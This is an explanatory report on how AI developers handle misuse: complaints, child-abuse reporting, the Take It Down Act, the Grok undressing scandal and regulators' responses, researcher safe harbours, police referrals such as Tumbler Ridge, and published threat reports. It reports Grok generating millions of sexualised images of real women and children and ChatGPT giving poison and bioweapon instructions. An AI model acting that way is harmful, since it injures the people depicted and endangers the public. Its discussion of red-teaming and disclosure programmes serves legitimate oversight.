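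Staff or software then have to sort complaints by urgency. A report of a child in danger can't wait behind complaints about wrong answers, and an intimate picture can spread further every hour. A threat of violence may also require deciding whether to alert the police. A new way round the safeguards can be urgent even if nobody has used it yet, because anyone who learns it can repeat it.

In the woman's case, investigators would look for the picture among the model's past outputs, if the developer keeps them, and for the account that requested it. They could delete the developer's copy, ban the account, or change the filters to block the same request in future. But they couldn't remove the picture from another company's social network, so she would have to complain there as well.

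The developer may tell the victim that it acted but not who made the picture, since the user has privacy rights too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, advises platforms to give each removal request a number and to tell the person who made the request whether they removed the picture and, if not, why. The FTC notes that the number helps the victim, the company and the police confirm they are discussing the same image.

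Anthropic invites complaints in its usage policy but doesn't promise a reply or a deadline. British law requires platforms to make illegal content easy to report, act appropriately on complaints, and take down the most serious illegal material "swiftly" once they know about it, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The US rule on intimate images sets a specific deadline of 48 hours.

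### Reporting child sexual abuse

US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children as soon as reasonably possible after they learn of it. They must also keep the evidence for a year. A company with at least 100 million monthly users can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure to report, and a smaller one up to $600,000.

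The law doesn't require companies to search for this material. A developer that scans every uploaded image will find far more to report than one that never looks, but both may be obeying the law. A complaint can give the company the knowledge that triggers the duty to report. Once it does, the company must report the material and cannot simply ban the user and close the case.

Anthropic goes further in its policy by promising to report activity that helps people produce or distribute such material, and cases in which a child may be at imminent risk of sexual abuse. The promise covers AI-generated images as well as photographs.

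### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The Take It Down Act, which became law on May 19, 2025, requires platforms to remove intimate pictures and videos shared without the subject's consent. The rule covers real photographs and what the law calls "digital forgeries", including those made with AI. Platforms had a year to prepare before enforcement began on May 19, 2026 (FTC, *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now*, 2026).

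A valid request must contain a signature, enough information to find the picture, a statement that the person did not consent, and contact details. People don't need an account to make one. Once the platform receives a valid request, it has 48 hours to remove the picture and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies it knows of. Victims whose requests go unanswered can complain on a website the FTC (2026) has set up. Each violation can cost a platform $53,088.

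The Act mainly covers services that "primarily" provide a forum for user content, but it also covers those that regularly publish, host or provide intimate content shared without consent. IAPP's *Take It Down Act how to comply as the FTC begins enforcement* explains that the test seems to apply to each service separately, so a company whose main business is something else can still be covered. It is unclear how broadly the FTC will define a "service". According to Traverse Legal's *TAKE IT DOWN Act Explained*, an AI company's position depends more on what its users can do than on what it calls itself.

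| AI service | Likely position under the Act |
|---|---|
| Social network with a built-in image generator | Covered |
| Image or video app with a public feed | Covered if sharing users' content is its main purpose |
| Chatbot that returns pictures privately | Probably not covered, unless it regularly provides intimate images without consent |
| Model that people download and run | The developer has nothing to remove, but a site that hosts the pictures may be covered |

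The Act has a large gap for victims of AI image editing. Its definition of an intimate image covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini will usually fall outside it. The Act also requires a platform to remove a picture but not to stop its own model from making another.

Two days is little time to check whether a request is honest. Platforms have a reason to remove pictures when in doubt, because they risk a penalty for wrongly leaving one up but generally can't be held liable to the person who posted it for removing it in good faith. That helps most victims, but it could also let someone suppress a lawful picture with a false complaint.

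### Grok's edits of real people

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on the social network X, which xAI owned at the time. Users could reply to someone's photograph, mention Grok and ask for a change, and the account would post the edited picture publicly. In late December 2025, large numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children or put them in sexual poses.

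Interest in Grok's images surged on December 31, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Some victims complained publicly on X, including a woman who demanded on January 5 that a sexualised picture of her be taken down immediately, saying she had never given permission.

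TechSpot's *Grok generating thousands AI undressing deepfakes every hour* quotes X as saying that it removed illegal content, permanently suspended accounts and worked with the police where necessary. X also said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. This put the responsibility on users, although the company's model had made the pictures and its account had posted them.

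### Counting the images

Three groups counted the pictures independently. In *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used one of Google's Gemini models to classify 20,000 images and checked 100 of them by hand. Conger and colleagues used one AI model to find pictures of women and another to judge whether they were sexual, then reviewed a selection themselves. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated from a random sample.

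| Count | Images examined | Dates | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 20,000 | December 25 to January 1 | 53% showed people in minimal clothing |
| The New York Times | 525,000 | January 1 to 7 | At least 41% were sexualised images of women, or about 1.8 million over nine days |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | December 29 to January 8 | 65% were sexualised, or about 3 million over 11 days |

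The counts differ partly because they measured different things. The Center for Countering Digital Hate included men and children, and it counted a picture as sexualised if the person was in underwear or swimwear. The New York Times figure covers only women and is deliberately conservative. But all three counts suggest that such requests made up a large part of the feature's use.

The estimate for children is less certain. The Center for Countering Digital Hate found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or about 0.5%. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* puts the total at 4.6 million images, which implies about 23,000 of children. With only 101 cases, chance alone could put the true figure between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, describes 23,000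 as a minimum and calls all the images child sexual abuse material. The sample supports neither claim, because 23,000 is a midpoint and the definition of sexualised images included ordinary swimwear.

AI Forensics found fewer such pictures. It checked by hand and identified 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of its collection. It gathered most of its images before the surge and used a narrower definition. Some of the children looked younger than five. Most of the others were teenagers who had posted pictures of themselves with a harmless request to Grok, and other users then asked for sexual versions.

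None of these counts directly showed whether the people pictured had consented. But Bouchaud found that 97.5% of replies mentioning Grok, including ordinary questions as well as image requests, came from someone other than the original poster. Only 6% of the images showed public figures, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users.

### xAI's restrictions

On January 8 or 9, X first limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users. This greatly reduced the number of pictures, and payment details make users easier to trace, but paying users could still get such pictures.

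On January 14, X announced that nobody, paying or not, could use Grok's account on X to edit real people into revealing clothing. It also said Grok would block pictures of real people in such clothing wherever they were illegal, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. Grok's separate app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

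X was also slow to remove pictures already posted. Of the 101 images of children in the sample, 29 were still public on January 15, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that people could still open a picture through its direct web address after X removed the post. Someone who had saved or shared that address could therefore keep using it after the victim thought the picture was gone.

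In March, xAI restricted image generation in the app and on the website to paying users too. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported in June that the service still hosted explicit fakes.

### What regulators have done

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January. All three restored access by February 1, after the company promised or introduced changes. Other authorities opened investigations, but most of these have moved much more slowly.

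| Authority | Action | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Opened an investigation into X on January 12 | Open, with no findings |
| European Commission | Opened an investigation into X on January 26 | Undecided |
| Privacy Commissioner of Canada | Found on June 11 that X Corp. and xAI had broken privacy law | xAI has accepted some recommendations |

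Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with each other, searches the internet or produces pornography. Ofcom can therefore investigate an illegal picture that Grok posts on X, but can't investigate the standalone Grok service for generating the same one. The gap is serious because the Internet Watch Foundation found that people had used the Grok app to make sexual images of children aged 11 to 13, according to Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses*.

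In October, Ofcom narrowed its investigation to illegal content, including how X handles complaints about it. During the investigation, Ofcom had already found that accounts without age checks could sometimes see pornography on X, and the company fixed this. If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) describes an investigation into whether X properly assessed the risks of adding Grok. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

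The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) has gone furthest, finding that xAI launched the tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about privacy. Commissioner Philippe Dufresne recommended suspending it until the companies had suitable protections, according to Narcity's *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* reports that the problem was continuing when Dufresne issued his findings.

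On December 2, an EU ban on AI systems that make such images took effect. Providers must have adequate technical safeguards before they offer a system in the EU (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). Unlike the Take It Down Act, the ban addresses the model itself. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the ban's wording refers to a person's "intimate parts" or "sexually explicit activities" (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*), so it may not cover many of the bikini pictures of adults that started the scandal.

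### Which step failed

The first failure came before most of the complaints, when xAI released the editing feature without reliable protection for the people in the photographs. Reviewers could have caught this before launch by uploading a stranger's picture and asking Grok to show the person in a bikini. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

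xAI then failed to turn complaints into a change to the feature. Users were already asking Grok to undress women in photographs in May 2025, and reporters had written about it, so the company had about seven months of warning. In January, it took until the second week to restrict the feature at all.

Faster removal alone would not have solved the problem. The New York Times estimate works out at more than 8,000 sexualised images of women an hour. If each reviewer could handle one image a minute, X would have needed about 140 reviewers working at any given moment, and each victim would first have had to find the picture. The Take It Down Act's removal rule, which took effect four months later, would have had the same weakness. Once complaints showed a pattern, the effective response was to switch off this kind of editing until it was safe.

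### Researchers who test models without permission

Researchers could measure Grok's output within days because it posted the pictures publicly, but studying X carries risks. Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 after it collected data on hate speech on the platform. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. Marsh says in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch into sexual images made without consent.

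With most AI products, researchers have to prompt the model themselves to find out whether it will do something harmful. Anthropic's usage policy forbids instructing a model to produce harmful outputs, including through jailbreaks, without prior authorisation from Anthropic. Someone who tests whether Claude will help with a scam could therefore lose their account, even if they report the result only to Anthropic.

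An account ban can deter careful researchers more than criminals. A university researcher uses their real name and may need the same account for other work, while a scammer can open a new one. When researchers ask the company for permission, it can also influence who studies its product and which questions they ask. Around the end of 2023, Midjourney banned the film artist Reid Southen after he showed that its model could produce images closely resembling frames from well-known films.

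In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues asked developers to protect researchers in two ways. Under a legal safe harbour, developers would promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow the rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts, for example by letting universities or another independent body approve researchers, or by giving suspended researchers a proper appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the idea.

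A developer that promises not to sue researchers may still not read their reports. To address this, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman, Appel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form on which researchers would describe the flaw, how to reproduce it, which systems it affects and how serious it is. Developers would run disclosure programmes that cover a broad range of flaws and protect the people who report them. A coordination centre would pass reports to other affected companies, since a jailbreak that works on one model often works on competitors' models.

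Security researchers have had similar arrangements for years, but flaws in AI models are harder to define. Everyone agrees that a password check that lets anyone in needs fixing. But a researcher who reports that a chatbot gives biased advice in 3% of conversations has to show a pattern, and the developer may still not accept that it is a flaw.

Developers have adopted parts of these proposals. OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft of the 2024 paper. Anthropic rewards people who find jailbreaks in its biology and chemistry safeguards. Google launched a separate reward programme for AI flaws in October 2025, but excluded jailbreaks and harmful answers, telling people to report those through the product's feedback button.

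Reward programmes don't always give researchers much independence. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a jailbreak that would defeat its biology safeguards on every question in a set. It chose the participants and required them to sign a confidentiality agreement. These restrictions are sensible for instructions about dangerous pathogens, but would be a poor model for research on bias or sexual images, where the public has a strong interest in the results.

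Developers have good reasons for some caution about outside research. They can't easily tell a researcher from an attacker, because an attacker who gets caught could claim to be doing research. Someone who publishes a jailbreak too early may help thousands of people use it. An open programme will also attract many weak reports, which staff have to read to find the serious ones.

These reasons justify conditions on research more than a general ban. A developer can keep its filters running and investigate suspicious accounts, and still promise researchers that it will restore their access and not sue them if they report a flaw promptly, keep no more harmful material than necessary and give the company time to fix it. Prior approval makes more sense for the most dangerous subjects, where a successful test could produce information that nobody should have.

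A developer's promise that its model will not produce child sexual abuse material is not enough. US law has no general research exemption for creating such images, so a researcher who produced them while testing a model could be committing a crime. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce this material, so that developers could fix the problem before a child became a victim.

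## When a developer alerts the police

A developer can close the account of someone who seems to be planning an attack, but that person may still carry it out. The developer can also make a referral, which means passing information about the user to the police or another authority. US law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about, but mostly leaves them to decide whether to report a threat of violence.

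### From a flag to a referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how a conversation can lead the company to alert the police. Suppose a man spends several evenings telling ChatGPT how much he hates his former colleagues, then asks when the night shift starts at a warehouse and how quickly police respond to a call. No single message contains a threat, but OpenAI's software also looks at users' behaviour and may flag the account.

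A trained reviewer then reads the flagged messages, the surrounding conversation and any relevant earlier activity. The reviewer can dismiss the case, ban the man or ask for a more detailed review. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the overall risk using "structured criteria". It notifies the police if the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

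The man in this example never said whom he would attack, how or when. OpenAI could still refer him to the police because its criteria don't require users to state those details. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* criticized the company for explaining little about how the system works.

Referrals can cross borders. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI gave the FBI information about a farmer in Brazil, and that the FBI forwarded it to the Brazilian justice ministry. The authorities accused the man of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. They held him for 54 days, then released him on August 13 with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt and argues that OpenAI handed over only the man's messages, without ChatGPT's replies.

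If the lawyer is right, investigators lacked context that OpenAI's reviewers could see. The replies might have shown that the man was inventing a story, or that the chatbot had encouraged him. OpenAI linked to a news report on this case as evidence that its referrals help disrupt violent plots.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On February 10, 2026, eight people died in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Police said the attacker, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, also injured about 25 people before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported later that month that OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025 without telling the police.

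OpenAI described how it had handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on February 26. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the user's account in June 2025. Human reviewers then considered whether she had broken the usage policy and whether to refer her to the police. OpenAI banned her but did not refer her, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning", which it then required for a referral.

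She got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. The company found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI employees had considered alerting the police before the company decided against it. O'Leary's letter mentions a human review but no disagreement among staff.

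British Columbia makes a stronger allegation in a lawsuit it announced in July. On September 21, the province said it had filed the suit in California. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reports the province's claim that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and that the company's leaders refused. No court has tested this claim.

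All three accounts could be true, since reviewers may have recommended a referral and executives may have decided that the case didn't meet the threshold. Whether that decision was reasonable depends largely on what Van Rootselaar wrote, and OpenAI has refused to give the province her chats. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether she described a plan or only vague violent fantasies.

The lawsuit argues that one call to the RCMP "could have prevented the tragedy". A call would have given the police eight months to act, but it is uncertain what they would have found or had the power to do. For now, the parties are arguing about where to hold the trial. Victims and their families have also sued in California, and in September OpenAI asked the court to dismiss dozens of their claims. The company said the cases belonged in British Columbia because they involved local policing, mental-health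 treatment, gun regulation and schools. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, replied that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the user.

OpenAI told Solomon that it had changed its referral process over the previous several months and would now refer the account it banned in June 2025. It also promised direct contacts with the Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks of the thresholds its automated systems use.

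Some of these changes seem to have come before the shooting. O'Leary did not mention applying the new criteria to accounts that OpenAI had already banned for violence. Applying them to those accounts might have led a reviewer to look at Van Rootselaar's case again in time to alert the police.

OpenAI's published test still contains the word "imminent". The attack came eight months after OpenAI banned the account, so a reviewer who took that word literally might not refer the same account to the police today. OpenAI says it would, so it must now interpret the word more loosely, but it has not explained how far off a danger can be and still count as imminent.

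### Questions about poisons and biological weapons

On July 25, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons or biological weapons. CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026) describes a surge in such questions after OpenAI upgraded ChatGPT in the summer of 2025. Some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought high-school biology students could follow, according to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*. Executives had reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers.

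Pearl (2026) recounts in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* that specialists in biology and terrorism later judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities, which the law did not require. The company told the Journal that most of the questions concerned poisons, and that it refers such cases when it considers them credible, real-world dangers.

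OpenAI's test works better for a threat to shoot someone than for a question about poison, because a person asking about poison may not mention a victim and could be a crime novelist or a worried parent. The published accounts don't establish how many of these users showed any intention to hurt someone, so they don't show that OpenAI should have reported them all.

There is still a good case for alerting the police on weaker evidence of intent when the subject is a weapon that could kill many people, because the potential harm is so great. The case is stronger if the model gave workable instructions rather than refusing, since the user keeps them after being banned and only someone outside the company can then stop the user from acting on them.

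### Three developers' rules

OpenAI's published rule is more specific than Anthropic's or that of ElevenLabs, the voice company.

| Developer | Published rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Notifies the police of an imminent and credible risk of harm to others | How it scores the risk, and how soon "imminent" is |
| Anthropic | May share data if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm, among other purposes | How likely or how soon the harm must be |
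| ElevenLabs | May cooperate with law enforcement | When it would contact the police on its own initiative |

OpenAI commits to notifying the police when a case meets its test, while ElevenLabs and Anthropic only reserve the right to share information. The ElevenLabs wording comes from ConductAtlas. Anthropic's wording has applied to consumer accounts since July 8, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). Anthropic's wording also covers property damage, fraud and other illegal activity, so it would permit many disclosures that OpenAI's test for violence would not. US law allows companies to volunteer information in an emergency that endangers someone, but as Tech Jacks Solutions points out, a conversation with Claude may resemble a therapy session more than an ordinary text message.

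Anthropic has a narrower rule for government requests. It requires valid legal process, such as a warrant or subpoena, unless it believes an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death.

Two recent cases suggest how Anthropic uses its discretion. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a user who claimed on a Friday afternoon in August that he had bought a rifle, and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned the account and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and by September 4 the police had not arrested him.

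About six weeks later, a woman in Florida told Claude she would attack the local sheriff's office, and wrote the next night that she had a new gun. Anthropic's monitoring flagged the messages, a human team read them, and the company reported her. She told investigators she used Claude as a diary. She now faces a second-degree felony charge (Wilkins, 2026, *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*).

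Both users named a target and a weapon, so even a rule with a high threshold for reporting would probably have covered them, and little can be learned from these cases about how Anthropic handles vaguer threats. Anthropic said its process had worked "as intended" in San Francisco, but a delay of more than three days could have been disastrous if the man had been serious. Brinsa accepts that the company had reason to report both users, but objects that it doesn't publish who decides, how quickly or by what threshold.

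### Arguments over a lower bar

The main argument for reporting more cases is that a missed attack can kill people, while a mistaken report usually does less harm. The developer may also be the only one who has seen the warning signs. A company that considers someone too dangerous to use its chatbot is hard to defend if it tells nobody who could protect the people around that person.

Some professions already have a duty to act. In 1969, a patient told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained the man and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her two months later. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* that therapists must take reasonable care to protect someone a patient seriously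 threatens.

The comparison with therapists has limits. A therapist knows the patient and can ask what a remark meant, whereas a reviewer reads a stranger's messages, which may include jokes and fiction. The duty in *Tarasoff* also protected a specific person the therapist could have identified. It would apply most easily to a user who threatens a named classmate, and less easily to one who only fantasises about violence. The case also shows that a referral may not be enough, since the police had the information and still released the man.

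A lower bar for reporting would lead companies to report more people who pose no danger, because real attackers are rare even among users whose messages sound violent. Armed officers arriving at the home of someone in a mental-health crisis can make the situation worse. Luke Neilson, whose organisation is campaigning against the Canadian bill, adds in *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* that companies could give the police private messages that officers would otherwise need a judge's permission to obtain. This objection is strong against routine reporting but weaker against emergency reporting, when there may be no time to go to a judge.

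People might also stop confiding in chatbots. If the woman in Florida had expected Anthropic to read her diary, she might have written it elsewhere, where Claude could not have encouraged her to get help. Fear of a police visit could keep people with violent thoughts from discussing them at all. Nobody knows how often this happens, and *Tarasoff* did not stop people from seeing therapists.

The concern about overloading the police is less persuasive at current numbers. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September, or just over two a day worldwide. Governments approached OpenAI in an emergency far less often, 28 times in the first half of the year. The load on police could still grow quickly if fear of lawsuits led every developer to report doubtful cases. Rijo notes that OpenAI did not say how many of its referrals led to arrests or charges, so it is hard to judge how much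 police time they waste.

A developer can also respond without calling the police. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts when it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. In October, it announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone fixates on violence, and that it could temporarily pause the account after repeated cases. These steps may help a troubled teenager without creating a police record, but they are a poor substitute for a police referral if the parent is the intended victim.

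The case for a lower bar is strongest for accounts that staff have already reviewed and banned for violence. Human review should have removed many false alarms, and the developer would report far fewer people than if it reported every flag. It would make sense to refer any of these users who seems seriously likely to hurt someone, even if the attack may be months away.

### Canada's proposed law

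Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, would require chatbot companies to be transparent about their reporting thresholds in crises, according to Digital Watch's *Canada introduces Safe Social Media Act targeting online harms and AI chatbots*. Under section 58(1), companies would have to tell a new Digital Safety Commission in their safety plans what criteria and processes they use, if any, for reporting users who may kill or seriously injure someone.

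The commission would also issue guidelines on when services should notify the RCMP, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*. This would not be a clear legal duty to report a particular threat, and the words "if any" suggest that a company could have no referral criteria. But if a company ignored the guidelines before an attack, its decision would probably be harder to defend.

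Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, with higher fines for offences. Neilson expects companies to protect themselves by reporting too much or leaving the Canadian market. Clear guidelines on when companies should report, and when they don't need to, could reduce that risk.

MPs debated the bill in October. In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticised the government for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. A House of Commons committee then planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of November 16. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that Marc Miller, the minister responsible for the bill, cited Tumbler Ridge when he defended it before the committee. Parliament could still amend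 the bill to require referrals, but until it passes some version, companies will keep setting their own thresholds in Canada too.

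## What developers publish about misuse

Referrals to the police are usually private, but developers also publish accounts of some of the misuse they have stopped. These threat reports give outsiders far more detail than ban totals do, describing who seems to have been behind an operation, what they used the model for and how the company responded. Two recent examples are Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) and OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8).

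### How a threat report is made

Investigators get leads from inside and outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists its detection tools, enforcement staff, partners and public sources. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case in Cambodia that began with a lead from WhatsApp. A tip from OpenAI about suspicious activity in Kenya led Anthropic to an account that was mass-producing political tweets.

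The investigators then look for other accounts in the same operation. In OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2026), two company investigators said they consider the language a user writes in, the user's apparent time zone and what the user tells the model about themselves. Someone who gives instructions in Chinese during Beijing office hours and asks for English posts in the voices of several Americans behaves very differently from a voter who wants help wording an opinion.

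AI agents now do much of the searching for misuse. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, said a broad search for material resembling a known Chinese campaign used to produce about 99% false positives. Investigators also have to consider innocent explanations, such as a user commenting on their own country's politics. They present their evidence to colleagues and need internal approval.

Careless users can be easy to identify. Staff at Iranian propaganda institutions disguised their location when they signed up for Claude, then named their employers in conversation. Other cases are much less certain. Anthropic thought a contractor for Chinese state security, rather than the agency itself, had tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria, but had only "low confidence" in that judgement.

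Investigators may also check material outside their own service. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that promoted a supposed research institute in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. It could not determine how the accounts' Russian operators were connected to a few real people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

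Anthropic also judges how much its model helped. In the Kenyan case, the user supplied the topics, talking points and hashtags, and Claude turned them into batches of 50 tweets. This saved time, but a person could have written the tweets by hand.

Banning all of a group's linked accounts together makes it harder for the group to carry on. In 2024, OpenAI banned an operation that was using its API to write for what looked like hundreds of fake social media accounts, and the whole operation went offline for about ten weeks. But a ban doesn't remove a group's accounts from other companies' platforms, so developers share what they know with those companies. When OpenAI told Meta about a scam centre in Cambodia that year, Meta took down far more accounts than OpenAI had identified and sent back information that helped OpenAI find other scam centres.

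The developer chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI started its reports in early 2024, when people were speculating about AI misuse but had little evidence of how it happened. By June 2026 it had identified 61 operations. It also publishes some that reached few people, including a Chinese operation whose tweets sometimes had only three views. It avoids explaining exactly how it detects such activity.

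### Anthropic's September report

Anthropic's report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation. All of them involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, except one distillation case that involved a Fable or Mythos model.

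Anthropic also tries to measure uplift, meaning how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have without it. It considers an operation's speed, scale and depth. For example, one group of criminals went from a single stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A Chinese unit that monitored religious groups had needed many teams of analysts, but with an AI assistant a single office could produce thousands of investigations a month. The person recruiting informants in Syria spoke no Arabic, yet kept up conversations in the local dialect for several days.

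These examples don't really measure how much AI helped. Anthropic can see what people did with Claude, but not how far the same people would have got with another model, a translator or a few more programmers. Nobody can say how much AI contributed to the three-hour time without knowing how long the same criminals used to take.

The clearest case of one person doing a team's work comes from Mali. Anthropic believes the user was an independent consultant working with the country's intelligence service. With Claude doing most of the engineering, the consultant built a platform to monitor about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It could collect calls and text messages, recognise people by voice and produce a file on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the platform did not require officers to provide one before it produced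 a file.

Anthropic banned the consultant and added ways to detect similar work. The ban kept the consultant from using Claude for further development, but a developer can't withdraw software that someone has already written with its model. Anthropic acknowledged in its report that the ban did not stop the platform, which ran a different model on local computers.

A ban could do more to disrupt the operation in Bangladesh, which needed Claude for every new batch of material. One person rotated among 29 accounts and used a custom program to invent news in Bengali that favoured the Awami League, which lost power in 2024. The program produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 false stories and 1,500 instructions for images, mostly for livestreams aimed at rural supporters with limited literacy. "No one knows the news is fake," the operator wrote. Anthropic found no evidence that the party had directed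 or paid for the work.

Anthropic banned the accounts and shared identifying details with the platforms that carried the videos. It expected the operator to try again with new accounts, so it built detection methods based on the operation's patterns of behavior.

### OpenAI's October report

OpenAI's October report covers two operations that hid behind invented people and organisations. The Russian one, which OpenAI calls Dark Clark, mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. It ran a supposed research platform called the Social Research Center through a fake persona named Mia Clark. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reported that the centre's local employees seem to have done their research in good faith, without knowing they worked for Russians.

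The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But in most cases OpenAI did not see them using its models to create campaign material, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The Iranian operation invented at least seven journalists and offered their articles on the war between the United States and Iran to real publications. ChatGPT helped polish the articles, write pitches to editors and draft internal reports. It also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted little attention. OpenAI found almost 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers. The company did not name the outlets, so their readers can't tell which articles were part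 of the operation.

OpenAI rates such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution. The scale has six categories, based on how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts.

| Category | Rough meaning | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with no spread to real audiences | Kenyan political tweets (Anthropic) |
| 2 | Several platforms without such spread, or one platform with it | Fake accounts aimed at Malaysian voters (Anthropic) |
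| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread to real audiences | The supposed institute in Israel (OpenAI) |
| 4 | Spread from social media into the news media | The fake journalists run from Iran |
| 5 | Amplification by prominent people | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A policy response or other concrete action, or a call for violence | None of the operations described here |

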